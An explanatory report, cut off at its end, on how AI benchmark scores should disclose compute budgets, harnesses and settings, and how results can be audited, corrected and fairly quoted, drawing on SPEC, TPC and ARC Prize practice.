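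- The expenditure saving is the most that a buyer can save by using the agent. Here the best choice is to spend $625 on the agent for 12.5 points, which would cost $1,250 from a person, so the saving is $625.

METR does not recommend one measure over the others, and each suits a different question. The table includes the simpler cost measures too.

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
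| How much more did this model compute at a higher setting? | Tokens, by type | Compares different models poorly |
| What would a customer pay? | Money at a dated list price | Goes out of date |
| How long would a user wait? | Elapsed time | Depends on server load and parallel attempts |
| What does a correct answer cost if the user can retry? | Cost per success | Leaves out checking unless the tester adds it |
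| Is the agent cheaper than a person at a required standard? | Relative cost at that score | Can change with the standard |
| Up to what budget does the agent do at least as well as a person? | Expenditure horizon | Has no finite value if the agent is always better |
| How much could a buyer save? | Expenditure saving | Needs both curves |

ARC Prize's figures allow a rough comparison of human and AI costs on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize paid people $115 per 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. A successful attempt therefore cost about $17.78. ARC-AGI-3's documentation lists 55 semi-private games, so Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game, or about 18 times as much. The human figure should also include failed attempts. If half of all attempts failed, a completed game would cost about $31, and Astra would be about 10 times as expensive.

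ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game at electricity prices. The fair comparison is with the cost of the electricity the model used, because the model's retail price also covers the provider's hardware and staff.

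## Writing the disclosure record

Many testers don't write down token counts, prices and attempt rules, so readers can't use them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. The testers had used different harnesses, and the label for the official harness had since moved to another version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite.

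### How much is missing

In May 2026 they published an audit of twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, including SWE-bench and OSWorld. The other four, including MMLU and HumanEval, are older tests in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper received 1, 0.5 or 0 on five fields, for full, partial or no disclosure. These are the averages:

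| Field | What the paper should state | Eight agent papers | Four older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, tasks used and version of the scoring program | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Software, prompt, tools, stopping rule and test environment | 0.44 | does not apply |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time and money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
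| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of inference. None fully specified its harness, mainly because none identified the exact copy of the test environment. AgentBench had the highest overall score, 0.70, and SWE-bench scored 0.20.

Without the harness field, the agent papers' mean would be slightly lower, at 0.36, so the field doesn't pull the mean down as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. Part of the gap comes from uneven scoring of cost. MBPP, an older programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the compute used in training, while SWE-bench got no marks for similar information.

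One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and according to the paper, a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. The audit also covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, so it is not evidence about the reports developers publish with new models.

Other evidence suggests developers' reports are no better. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources. Twenty of these were on SWE-Bench Pro, and most of those 20 were company blog posts. Fifteen of the 20 gave no token budget, turn cap, time limit, cost limit, number of submissions or number of attempts. Some companies may have given these details in a separate document, but a reader of the post would not see them.

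In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) studied reporting on a much larger scale, combining about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in one database. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. These settings are the temperature and the output limit and, for agents, also the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators' entries filled 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' entries filled none.

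These figures probably overstate the problem. The database takes many results automatically from leaderboards and evaluation software, so a setting a developer reported only in a PDF may count as missing. Temperature is also a poor test of disclosure for models that do not let users change it.

The missing settings matter most when reports disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where more than one organisation reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader cannot tell whether the testers ran different tests or somebody made a mistake.

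### What existing standards require

SPEC's disclosure rules require enough detail for someone else to reproduce a public result. The tester must publish the results page, the configuration file, a description of the hardware and software, and every setting that differs from the default. Leaving out the hundreds of unchanged settings keeps the report manageable. The tester must also describe each tuning option well enough for a technical reader to form a preliminary view of whether to use it too.

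The TPC's full disclosure reports also let readers recompute the result. Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (1998) is typical of the period. Fujitsu's database server processed 605,119 orders in 30 minutes, which gives the headline figure of 20,170.63 orders per minute. The itemised price list, which includes items as small as 20 fibre-optic cables at $175 each, totals $2,224,842.20 over five years, or $110.30 for each order per minute. A repeat run gave a result about 0.2% lower. The appendices contain the source code of the test programs and the scripts that simulated the users. An AI tester could also let readers recompute its results by publishing the outcome and token use of every attempt.

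Standards written for AI are more specific about models but less strict about compute. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each criterion has a minimum level, which earns half credit, and a full level. For elicitation, the minimum is a brief description of the prompts, the sampling strategy (such as taking the best of several answers), the tools and the harness. Only full credit requires the report to state resource limits, such as the maximum tokens or time, and sampling parameters, such as temperature.

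A developer can earn half credit without disclosing a token budget. This is too lenient when the developer might cite a low score as evidence that a model is safe. The minimum disclosure should include the budget, which takes only one line to write.

Even the example of exemplary reporting that McCaslin and colleagues offer omits important details. The tester generates five responses to each question and selects "the highest-scoring response", but a reader cannot tell whether the scores come from the answer key, which would make the result pass@5, or from a separate selector. It is also unclear whether reasoning tokens count toward the limit of 16,384 tokens per response. In a table of results, the score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the tester raises the resource limit and switches from the mean of five runs to the best of five, so a reader cannot tell which change helped.

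Reuel and colleagues are more permissive. They let testers leave any field blank, and readers can see which ones are blank. Moghadasi and Ghaderi provide a template that software can fill in, with entries for the harness version, the run date and the tokens used. The template has no entry for reasoning effort, the total token budget, compaction or oracle feedback.

### One record for an AI score

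The following record combines these standards and adds the missing settings. It starts with the claim the score is meant to support, in line with OpenAI's playbook, and then lists eleven required fields.

| Required field | What to write | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Exact version identifier, interface used, first and last day of testing | Providers can change the model behind a name |
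| Reasoning effort | The provider's label and any limit on reasoning per reply | The same label means different things on different models |
| Budget | Tokens allowed per attempt, which tokens count, and any limit on time, turns or money | A model may fail only because the attempt ended too soon |
| Harness | Name, version, maker and any modifications | The same model can score very differently in another harness |
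| Tools | Everything the model could use, including internet access | Tools change the task, and a model with internet access might find the answers |
| Context handling | What the model keeps between turns, including its reasoning, and when compaction starts | A model that loses its earlier work may have to repeat it |
| Attempts and selection | Attempts planned and completed, submissions allowed, feedback given, and how these became one score | The mean of five attempts and the best of five measure different things |
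| Scoring | Who or what marked the answers, with the version, and any partial credit | A lenient grader raises scores, especially over many attempts |
| Tasks | Number run, number in the full benchmark, how the tester chose them, and any omissions | The selected tasks may be easier than the rest |
| Tokens and cost | Tokens used, by type, and the cost at a dated list price | Two systems with the same score may differ greatly in cost |
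| Changes | What differs from the tester's last report on this benchmark | Readers may otherwise credit the model with a gain that came from the method |

Other fields are useful but optional:

- **Sampling parameters.** Following SPEC's rule on defaults, the tester has to give the temperature and similar settings only if they differ from the provider's defaults.
- **Full prompts.** These let other testers check for instructions that helped or hindered the model.
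- **How attempts ended.** The number that succeeded, gave up or ran out of budget shows which limit mattered. This field should be compulsory for anyone who claims that more tokens would not have helped.
- **Elapsed time.** People who will have to wait for an answer need this, along with the number of attempts that ran in parallel.
- **A fingerprint of the test environment.** This is a short code calculated from the contents of the files, so that anyone repeating the test can confirm they have the same copy.

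Each score needs its own record. Two records side by side would have made it obvious that ARC Prize's headline scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 came from different effort levels as well as different harnesses.

### The record for AISI's FrontierMath run

AISI's study of inference compute is a good test of the record because its methods are unusually well documented. The table shows what McFadyen and colleagues disclosed about their FrontierMath run and what they left out. They claimed a lower bound on what simple ways of adding compute can achieve.

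| Field | What the paper states | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6; GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Version identifiers, interface, dates of testing |
| Reasoning effort | "xhigh" for Claude models and "high" for GPT models, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply | Nothing |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning; 90 minutes per reply; 180 seconds per tool call | How cached input counts, whether the models knew their budget |
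| Harness | One simple agent harness for all models, built in Inspect | Version of Inspect |
| Tools | Command line, Python with eight named mathematics libraries, a tool for submitting answers | Library versions, internet access |
| Context handling | Inspect's default compaction, which starts above 130,000 tokens | Whether the models kept their reasoning between replies |
| Attempts and selection | Ten attempts per task, five of them with oracle feedback; up to 999 submissions per attempt; the best submission counts | Number of attempts restarted after a timeout |
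| Scoring | A checking program for each problem, pass or fail; 30 seconds to run an answer and 120 to check it | Nothing |
| Tasks | 12 problems from the public set | Number of problems in the full benchmark |
| Tokens and cost | A graph of success against tokens used | Token totals by type, cost in money |
| Changes | A warning that scores are not directly comparable with published ones | Whether AISI had run the benchmark before |
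| Sampling parameters (optional) | None for the tested models | Temperature |
| Full prompts (optional) | The message the model received after each submission | The opening prompt |
| How attempts ended (optional) | Percentages for each outcome | Nothing |
| Elapsed time (optional) | None | Total time, number of parallel attempts |
| Environment fingerprint (optional) | One isolated container per attempt | The fingerprint |

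The blanks for the model version and dates are the most serious. Someone who repeated the GPT-5.4 test and got a different score could not rule out that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Most of the other blanks would matter only to someone trying to reproduce the run closely. The software probably had the information for many of them during the test, such as the version of Inspect and the number of tokens of each type.

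The optional field on how attempts ended is one of the most informative. Without feedback, 94.2% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 5.8% used up the budget of 10 million tokens. With feedback, 64.7% ended with a correct answer, 30.3% with repeated answers and 5.0% when the budget ran out. Each condition had 360 attempts, so only about 20 in each used the full budget. A reader who knew only the budget and the average score would probably assume that the models worked on the problems for much longer than they did.

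The reason for a setting can be as useful as its value. McFadyen and colleagues chose a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per reply because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. A reader who knows this can see that it is worth testing other limits for difficult mathematics with tools, where the best limit may be different.

### Hidden reasoning and changing model names

Testers often can't publish a model's reasoning because the provider doesn't show it to them. They can still record the number of reasoning tokens and whether the model could use its earlier reasoning on later turns. They should label the token count as provider-reported, since nobody outside the provider can check it.

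Some settings are unknown even to the tester, such as how many parallel attempts a "pro" product makes before it answers. SPEC has testers write "NP", for "not published", when a cloud company does not reveal some characteristic of the storage in a rented machine. An AI tester can write "NP" for settings the provider does not reveal and "not recorded" for information the tester failed to save, so that readers can tell the two apart.

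A model name may not identify which model was tested, because a provider can replace the model behind the name without telling anyone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers published months apart may both report results for "gpt-4o" but have tested different models. They ask for the run date so that readers can check it against the provider's list of changes, but acknowledge that they cannot make a provider publish such a list.

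SPEC requires the product name a customer would use to order the software and makes the exact build number optional. AI reports need both. If a provider offers a dated version that it promises not to change, the tester should use it. For a model with openly available weights, the tester can publish a fingerprint of the weight files.

If the only available model name can point to different versions over time, the tester can run a small set of tasks at the start and end of the evaluation. A large difference in results would suggest the provider had switched models midway. A small change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs, so this check is much weaker than using a fixed version.

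### Models that are not yet available

SPEC lets a company publish a result for a system it has not shipped if it has firm plans to make every component generally available within three months. The company must give the planned dates. It may test pre-release software if it has committed to including the features that affect performance in the final product. If the system is not available within three months, the result no longer complies with the rules. The company must also publish a new result if it learns that the final system will be more than 1.75% slower overall.

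The TPC allows more time, and Fujitsu gave an availability date 175 days after its report.

These rules would work well for the scores that AI developers advertise. A developer that publishes a score for an unreleased model could state when customers will have access to the model, test the released version and correct the published score if the new one differs. AI scores are too noisy for SPEC's 1.75% threshold, so the developer should make the correction when the difference is clearly larger than the margin of error.

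A rule that invalidates results for unavailable products would harm safety testing. Evaluators need to test a model before its release, and the developer may decide not to release it because of the results. The public has a strong interest in those results, even though no customer will be able to reproduce them.

The record should identify the version tested and how it relates to the version people can use. For example, AISI received two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues state that their cybersecurity results come from the newer one. McCaslin and colleagues require a developer to state whether the tested model was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only other versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how much their capabilities differ from the released model's.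 This estimate can be rough; the developer could, for example, run both versions on a benchmark that is still difficult for them.

Developers should not assume that safeguards lower the score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed the safeguards had also made the model less capable.

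### Confidential harnesses and dangerous questions

Some testers cannot describe their harness because they don't know everything it does. SPEC gives an imaginary example of a company installation script that makes 73 documented changes to a computer and 278 undocumented ones, including 34 that nobody remembers. Seventeen of the changes affect performance, and four of those are among the forgotten ones. The tester would have to find and document all 17, and decides instead to start again with the software that customers receive. A harness that a company has built up over several years may also have forgotten features that affect the score. If its owners can't list them, they can run the model in a public harness instead.

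Other testers know what their harness does but want to keep the details from competitors. They can withhold the code and describe each feature in enough detail for a technical reader to judge whether it is worth using, as SPEC requires for compiler options. They can also publish a fingerprint of the harness files, so that an outside reviewer who later receives the files can confirm that they are the ones used in the test. The fingerprint doesn't reveal how the harness works.

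If details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues allow the developer to show them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement can support a claim about how well a model performs with strong elicitation. It is less useful for comparing models, because other providers cannot run their models in the same harness. A comparison would still need results from a shared harness.

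Tests related to biological weapons raise another problem, because the questions themselves could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer can publish part of a question safely. Their sample removes the name of the pathogen and the method of modifying it. It keeps the list of points the answer had to cover, the type of laboratory assumed and the approximate length of the removed passages, so a reader can still judge how demanding the question is.

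Even when an evaluation's questions are dangerous, developers rarely have a reason to withhold its compute settings. An attacker learns little from knowing that a model had five attempts and 10 million tokens, but a reader needs this information to judge whether a low score is reassuring. Techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards are an exception, and STREAM lets developers omit them from the public report if at least one third party has received them.

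### Getting testers to fill it in

Testers may ignore even a well-designed form if it takes too long to complete. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators who fill in a new form often have to repeat information already in a model report, and that earlier documentation of this kind has not been widely adopted. Most of STREAM's criteria apply to each evaluation separately, so a report on ten evaluations could need well over a hundred answers, although many would be only a few sentences long and some could cover several evaluations.

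Software can write most of the record. SPEC's tools generate the results page, and another compulsory tool examines the computer and records its configuration. In the resulting file, the tester may correct the descriptions above a marker but may not change anything below it. An AI harness could produce a similar file, with the dates, token counts and outcome of each attempt in the protected part and the tester's explanations in the editable part.

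This would not take much programming. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent harnesses save a record at the end of every run. A separate 90-line program checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, but it can't detect false or absurd values. It would accept a temperature of 999, for example. The database that Reuel and colleagues use can already import logs from several evaluation frameworks, including Inspect, which AISI used for its FrontierMath run.

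With a log like this, a person would have to write only the entries that need explaining, mainly why the tester left out certain tasks, how they combined several attempts into one score, and what has changed since the last report. That is a reasonable amount of work to require for every published score, including those from small university groups.

The required fields also need enforcement. Reuel and colleagues set no pass mark and rely on readers noticing the blanks. In their data, the field for a link to a preregistration, a plan published before the test, was blank for every benchmark. This suggests that testers will not fill in extra fields just because a form includes them. SPEC's tools are stricter and mark a result as invalid if the file describing the tuning options is missing, but the tester can add the file later without repeating the test.

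A leaderboard could apply the same rule without waiting for model providers to agree on a standard. It would accept a log with each score, check the eleven required fields automatically and hold back the result until every field had an entry. Testers could enter "Not published" for information that only the provider has. If they chose to withhold information, the entry would have to name the outside party that had seen it.

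## Having results checked, corrected and fairly quoted

A leaderboard can check automatically that a disclosure record is complete, but not that it is true. To verify results, the TPC requires an auditor to approve them before publication, while SPEC mostly trusts testers and lets competitors and committees investigate afterwards. ARC Prize runs the tests itself.

| | TPC, main benchmarks | SPEC CPU 2026 | ARC Prize |
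|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The company publishing the result (the sponsor) | The company publishing the result | ARC Prize |
| Check before publication | A certified auditor | Optional review by other members | ARC Prize's own procedures |
| Who pays for the check | The sponsor | Members through their dues, non-members through a fee | ARC Prize, from donations |
| How others can object | A formal challenge, normally within 60 days | A request for the raw files or a review | By writing to ARC Prize, which decides whether to investigate |
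| Main penalties | Withdrawal, a fine, expulsion | "NC" (non-compliant) in place of the scores | Removal, public notice, a ban from testing |

### The TPC's auditors and challenges

Before 1994, a company could publish a TPC result without an audit, or hire any independent person to do one. According to TPC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the council has required approval by one of its certified auditors since 1 January 1994. About two decades later, it added a less demanding approval process for its Express benchmarks.

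TPC (2024) sets out the current procedure in its policies. Auditors are individuals, not firms. A candidate normally has to score at least 85% on an exam, work as an apprentice to an existing auditor, and convince an interview board and then the council's members.

The sponsor picks an auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays the auditor directly. This creates a conflict of interest, because a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. To limit the damage, the TPC can revoke an auditor's certification, and auditors are free to discuss everything related to compliance once the sponsor files its full disclosure report.

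The auditor checks the programs, hardware and prices, then the test method, then the output of each run. The sponsor vouches for the truth of its disclosures, and the auditor concentrates on whether the method could produce a compliant result. An unusually high score warrants a closer look. If a sponsor has automated its tests and little has changed since the last audit, the auditor may check just the changes. If a rule is ambiguous, the auditor should choose the stricter reading.

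The TPC acknowledges that an audit cannot guarantee compliance, so it also lets any member, including the sponsor's competitors, challenge any part of a result for 60 days after the TPC posts it. The sponsor has seven days to reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, both sides argue their case before a board of seven representatives from member companies. The board makes a recommendation, and the full council votes no later than its second general meeting after the challenge. If the council does not vote by then, the result stands.

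The outcome depends partly on the size of the error. Suppose a company reports 20,000 orders per minute and the correct figure is 19,700. The error is about 1.5%, below the TPC's 2% threshold, so the result can usually stay if the sponsor adds a note explaining the problem and its effect. If the correct figure is 19,500, the error is about 2.6% and the TPC withdraws the result. Some faults, such as using benchmark specials or products that customers cannot buy, lead to withdrawal whatever their effect on the score. If a sponsor withdraws a result early, the review still continues to a ruling.

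The procedure has two weaknesses. Board members can vote on cases that involve their own companies, and the council can reopen a reviewed result only for fraud, serious violations, or problems with price or availability. The TPC limits reopening because results soon lose their commercial importance and its members have limited time. But a hidden fault like Intel's compiler optimisation may take years to find. SPEC could act on it in 2024, while the TPC would first have had to decide whether the violation was serious.

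For an Express benchmark, the sponsor runs TPC-supplied software that produces log files. A board of at least three experts can then review the result in place of an auditor. The board has ten business days to finish its review, and no member may review their own company's result. AI leaderboards could easily copy this process, since a standard harness already logs most of what reviewers would need.

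### SPEC's reliance on reproducibility

SPEC openly assumes that testers are honest. It employs no independent auditors for its processor benchmarks, and a company can publish a result without showing it to anyone first. The main safeguard is that someone else should be able to buy the same parts, run the same programs and get nearly the same score.

Companies that want a result on SPEC's website have to submit it for a review that typically takes two weeks. The procedure in SPEC (2024) assigns at least one member to read each result closely. That reviewer should not work for a company whose technology affected the score. If this is impractical, the committee adds more reviewers. A tester who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to the steering committee and then to SPEC's board.

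Results published elsewhere get less attention, but any SPEC member can request the raw files, and the tester has 10 working days to supply them. The files become public at once. In SPEC's example, Company A advertises a score of 1,000. Company B requests the files, finds that A's machine used 50 chips, and can then tell customers that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

A committee can also reopen a published result. If it finds a violation, SPEC replaces every score with "NC" and states the reason at the top of the page, where the company may explain how it fixed the problem. Keeping the page lets readers who remember a score find out what happened to it. SPEC's *Non-Compliant Results History*, a list kept by its graphics groups, also notes when a company reported its own violation, as IBM did for a ThinkPad result from 2002. AI developers who correct their own scores should get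 the same credit.

### ARC Prize's own tests

ARC Prize avoids many of these disputes by running the tests itself on tasks it has not published, so a developer cannot choose the best of several runs or leave out difficult tasks. But ARC Prize has to show that it is impartial, and it takes money from companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize Foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* named five AI labs as donors and said their money would go towards developing ARC-AGI-3.

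ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified Official Testing Policy* requires the foundation to publish the names of all donors and the computing credits it receives from labs. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles or pending jobs they have with a lab whose models the foundation tests, and stay out of decisions about that lab. The foundation publishes results within 30 days of finishing a test or, for an unreleased model, within 30 days of its release. This stops a donor from hiding a bad score, unless the model is never released.

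ARC Prize Foundation has a panel of three academics, from New York University, the Santa Fe Institute and Columbia, who review its policy and general method. When the foundation launched the panel, with four members, it said they would audit the testing process. The current policy describes a high-level review that does not cover every result. An outside reviewer of individual results would probably have asked why all 12 GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than the foundation's $10,000 limit.

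If someone targets the hidden tasks or manipulates a result, the ARC Prize Foundation can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the offender, permanently if necessary. The panel advises on such cases and the foundation's board makes the recommendation.

The hidden tasks are not perfectly secure either. To test a hosted model, ARC Prize must send them to the provider's servers, and it relies on agreements that bar the provider from storing them. For outside submissions, it also compares scores on public and hidden tasks. On ARC-AGI-3 it accepts a difference of up to 15 points, so a moderate leak could go undetected.

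NIST, the US government's standards institute, launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on data they have not seen. It will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

### What an auditor could examine in an AI result

When a developer runs its own test, an auditor can start with the settings file. It should match the public record on model version, effort level, token budget and prompt, and it should predate the first scored run. The auditor can then check the logs to see whether the harness applied those settings. For example, the file may allow one submission per attempt while the log shows three.

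The auditor can read a random sample of the logs instead of all of them. If 5% of the attempts contain a fault, such as an extra retry or a successful cheat, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty attempt (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

An auditor can use billing records to find runs that the developer left out. Suppose a report describes five runs of 100 tasks, with an average of 2 million tokens per attempt, or 1 billion tokens in total. If the provider billed the project for 1.6 billion, the extra 600 million would be enough for three more complete runs. The extra tokens may have come from practice runs or server failures, but the developer should have to explain them. A company that tests its own model receives no bill, so the auditor would need records of the jobs run on its computers instead.

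Rerunning a sample of tasks is the most direct check, but random variation limits what it can detect. In the earlier example, a developer ran a test five times and published only the best score, 53%, when the average was 50%. If an auditor repeated the whole test once, the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. A rerun could expose a score that is 10 points too high, but it is much easier to find out from billing records and logs that a developer published only its best run.

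Even complete records from one account would not show tests run from another. The developer should therefore sign a statement that it has listed every run of the benchmark on that model, as a TPC sponsor vouches for its disclosures. The statement gives the auditor a specific claim to check, and makes it more embarrassing for the developer if an unlisted run is found later.

Auditors also need permission to report what they find. The TPC strongly encourages sponsors to release auditors from confidentiality about compliance problems, even if the sponsor never publishes the result, but does not require it. For an AI safety test, that release should be a condition of the audit. Otherwise a developer could cancel publication after a worrying result and keep the auditor silent.

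### Why a rerun proves less for a hosted model

Unlike a purchased computer, a hosted model may change between a test and its rerun, since its provider can replace it, change how long it reasons or alter the software around it. If a rerun gives a lower score, an outsider often can't tell whether the original score was wrong, the service changed or the difference is due to chance.

Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, describes Anthropic's launch page for Claude Opus 5.5, which compared the new model with Opus 5 on nine benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. The page stated that testing used maximum effort but, according to Maier, did not give the effort level behind the Opus 5 scores, so readers could not tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the setting. Maier does not accuse Anthropic of choosing a lower setting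 for the older model.

Maier's claim that nobody outside the company can check the comparison goes a little too far. Opus 5 was still on sale, so a tester with access to the benchmark could run it at each effort level and see which score came closest to 29.0%. But a mismatch would be inconclusive, because Anthropic might have changed the service since its own test. Stating the effort level on the launch page would have been easier and more reliable.

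Providers could make reruns much more useful by keeping the exact version they tested. SPEC can replace a system's scores with "NA" ("not available") if a part that affects performance becomes unavailable for 30 days or more within 90 days of the system's release. An AI leaderboard could do the same when a provider withdraws a tested version too soon. The provider would only have to make the old model available to evaluators on request, not keep selling it.

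Evaluators would also need to see settings that customers cannot, such as the limit on reasoning, any hidden instructions and the number of parallel attempts behind each answer. They could then run the same tasks on the retained version and through an ordinary customer account. If the retained version did much better, customers might not be getting the model that produced the published score.

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Anyone can keep a copy and run it years later, although the software used to run it can still affect the score.

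### Quoting a result fairly

A result can pass every check and still mislead when a company quotes it in an advertisement. SPEC and the TPC therefore have separate rules for public claims.

The fair-use rules of SPEC (2026) require anyone who quotes a result to name a public source and give the date they retrieved it. A comparison must also state its basis. "The best score among industry-leading servers" breaks this rule because it is unclear which servers count. SPEC would allow a claim to the best score among servers with Art Deco paint, because the basis can be arbitrary as long as it is clear. A company does not have to update a dated claim when a competitor later does better.

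SPEC requires any public claim based on a SPEC CPU 2026 result to include the base score. The one exception is that a company may publish an estimated peak score without an estimated base score.

SPEC calls any number that does not come from a fully compliant test an estimate. An estimate could come from a simulation or from a normal test that broke a single rule. Companies must write "est." or "estimated" beside each estimate, not in a footnote, and the label must also be visible in any graph. Researchers who break the rules for a good reason can write "(nc)" after the number instead.

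The TPC is stricter and requires that a knowledgeable reader be able to verify every claim from public information, which rules out estimates because nobody can verify them. In an example from its policies, two companies each announce an estimate of 40,000 orders per minute. One later measures 41,000 and the other 35,000. Both broke the rules by announcing an estimate, but the second did more harm because its estimate was too high.

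SPEC's approach is better for AI, where estimates are often useful, such as when a tester has run only a sample of the tasks or tested a version that differs from the one on sale. The number should be labelled as an estimate wherever it appears, because people copy tables and graphs without the surrounding text.

Launch announcements often include scores for a competitor's model. Under TPC rules, a company that tests a competitor's product without permission must wait 60 days before publicising the result, and during that time the competitor can object that the tester did not make a good-faith effort to get the best performance. An AI developer could meet the same standard without the delay by using the settings the competitor recommends and publishing the logs.

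### A misleading launch claim, rewritten

Here is an invented announcement from an invented company, Larch:

"Larch 3 sets a new record on RepairBench: 81%, against 64% for Birch 2, at half the price."

Every number in Larch's comparison is accurate. Larch got the 81% with prompts tuned to the benchmark and eight attempts at each task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 64% comes from Birch's own launch page and measures one attempt per task on an older version of the benchmark. "Half the price" refers to the price per token, but Larch 3 uses more than twice as many tokens. Larch had also tested both models under the same conditions but left those results out.

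A fair version would be longer:

"On RepairBench 2, which has 500 tasks, Larch 3 solved 66% per attempt and Birch 2 solved 63%. We averaged five attempts at each task, using the same harness for both models, a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt and each provider's recommended effort level. The standard error of the difference is 2 points, so this test does not show which model is better. The average attempt cost $3.10 with Larch 3 and $2.80 with Birch 2, at list prices on 1 December 2026. With tuned prompts and eight attempts, Larch 3 solved 81% of the tasks at least once. We have not tested Birch 2 that way. We ran all the tests in November 2026, and nobody outside Larch has verified the results. The full records are on our website."

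| Change | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| The 66% comes first, and the 81% no longer appears alone | SPEC requires the base score in any public claim |
| The 64% is gone | SPEC bars comparisons between major versions of a benchmark |
| "New record" is gone | SPEC requires a dated source and a clear basis |
| The cost of an attempt replaces "half the price" | The TPC bars price comparisons based on results without a price/performance figure |
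| The announcement admits that nobody has verified the scores | MLCommons requires a footnote saying so for results it has not reviewed |

Larch's marketing department would not like this version because it cuts the lead from 17 points to an inconclusive 3. If only one sentence fits, it should be the first, with a link to the rest.

### What gives the rules force

SPEC and the TPC are private organisations, but they have some legal power over people who quote their benchmarks. Anyone who uses SPEC's processor benchmarks accepts a licence that requires every public result to follow SPEC's rules or be labelled an estimate. The TPC gives its specifications away and relies on its trademark, so a company that ignores its rules can still run the test but may not use the TPC's name to advertise the score.

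The TPC can also fine its members, usually $500 to $2,000 for a major violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if the member had another major fair-use violation in the previous four years. These sums are small for a large computer maker. A TPC press release about the violation is probably a much stronger deterrent, as is having to withdraw a result, since competitors can then point to the withdrawal.

Most AI benchmark owners have less control over how scores are reported. If the tasks are public and the licence is permissive, anyone can run them in any harness and announce a score. An owner could register the benchmark's name as a trademark and allow its use only with a complete record. ARC Prize does something similar with its "Verified" badge, which only the makers of verified systems may display. It also has more control because it keeps tasks hidden, so nobody can get an official score without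 its cooperation.

AI competitors already scrutinise each other, as the disputes over Grok 3 and ARC-AGI-3 showed. But these arguments took place in blog posts and on social media, where nobody had to produce raw files within 10 days or answer a challenge within seven. An AI consortium could add those deadlines without inventing new tests.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

A few laws now require AI developers to evaluate their most capable models, but they set few rules on what developers must disclose when they publish a score. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and document the results. Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, they should adjust settings such as inference compute, tools and the software around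 the model to avoid underestimating what the model can do. However, the detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a safety claim based on a deliberately small token budget, but it doesn't require developers to publish the budget. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, also concentrates on safety plans and serious incidents.

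NIST's guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 it published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. NIST took comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into the reliability of agents. On 24 November NIST released another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

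An international network of government AI institutes, including ones from the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, finished its first best-practice document in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But the document, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out the interpretation of results and the special problems of testing agents, for which it refers readers to NIST and METR. Token budgets, harnesses and compaction matter most for agents.

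A regulator or government buyer could make this advice mandatory without a new law by refusing to consider scores submitted without a complete record. A large customer could do the same in its contracts.

### What checking costs

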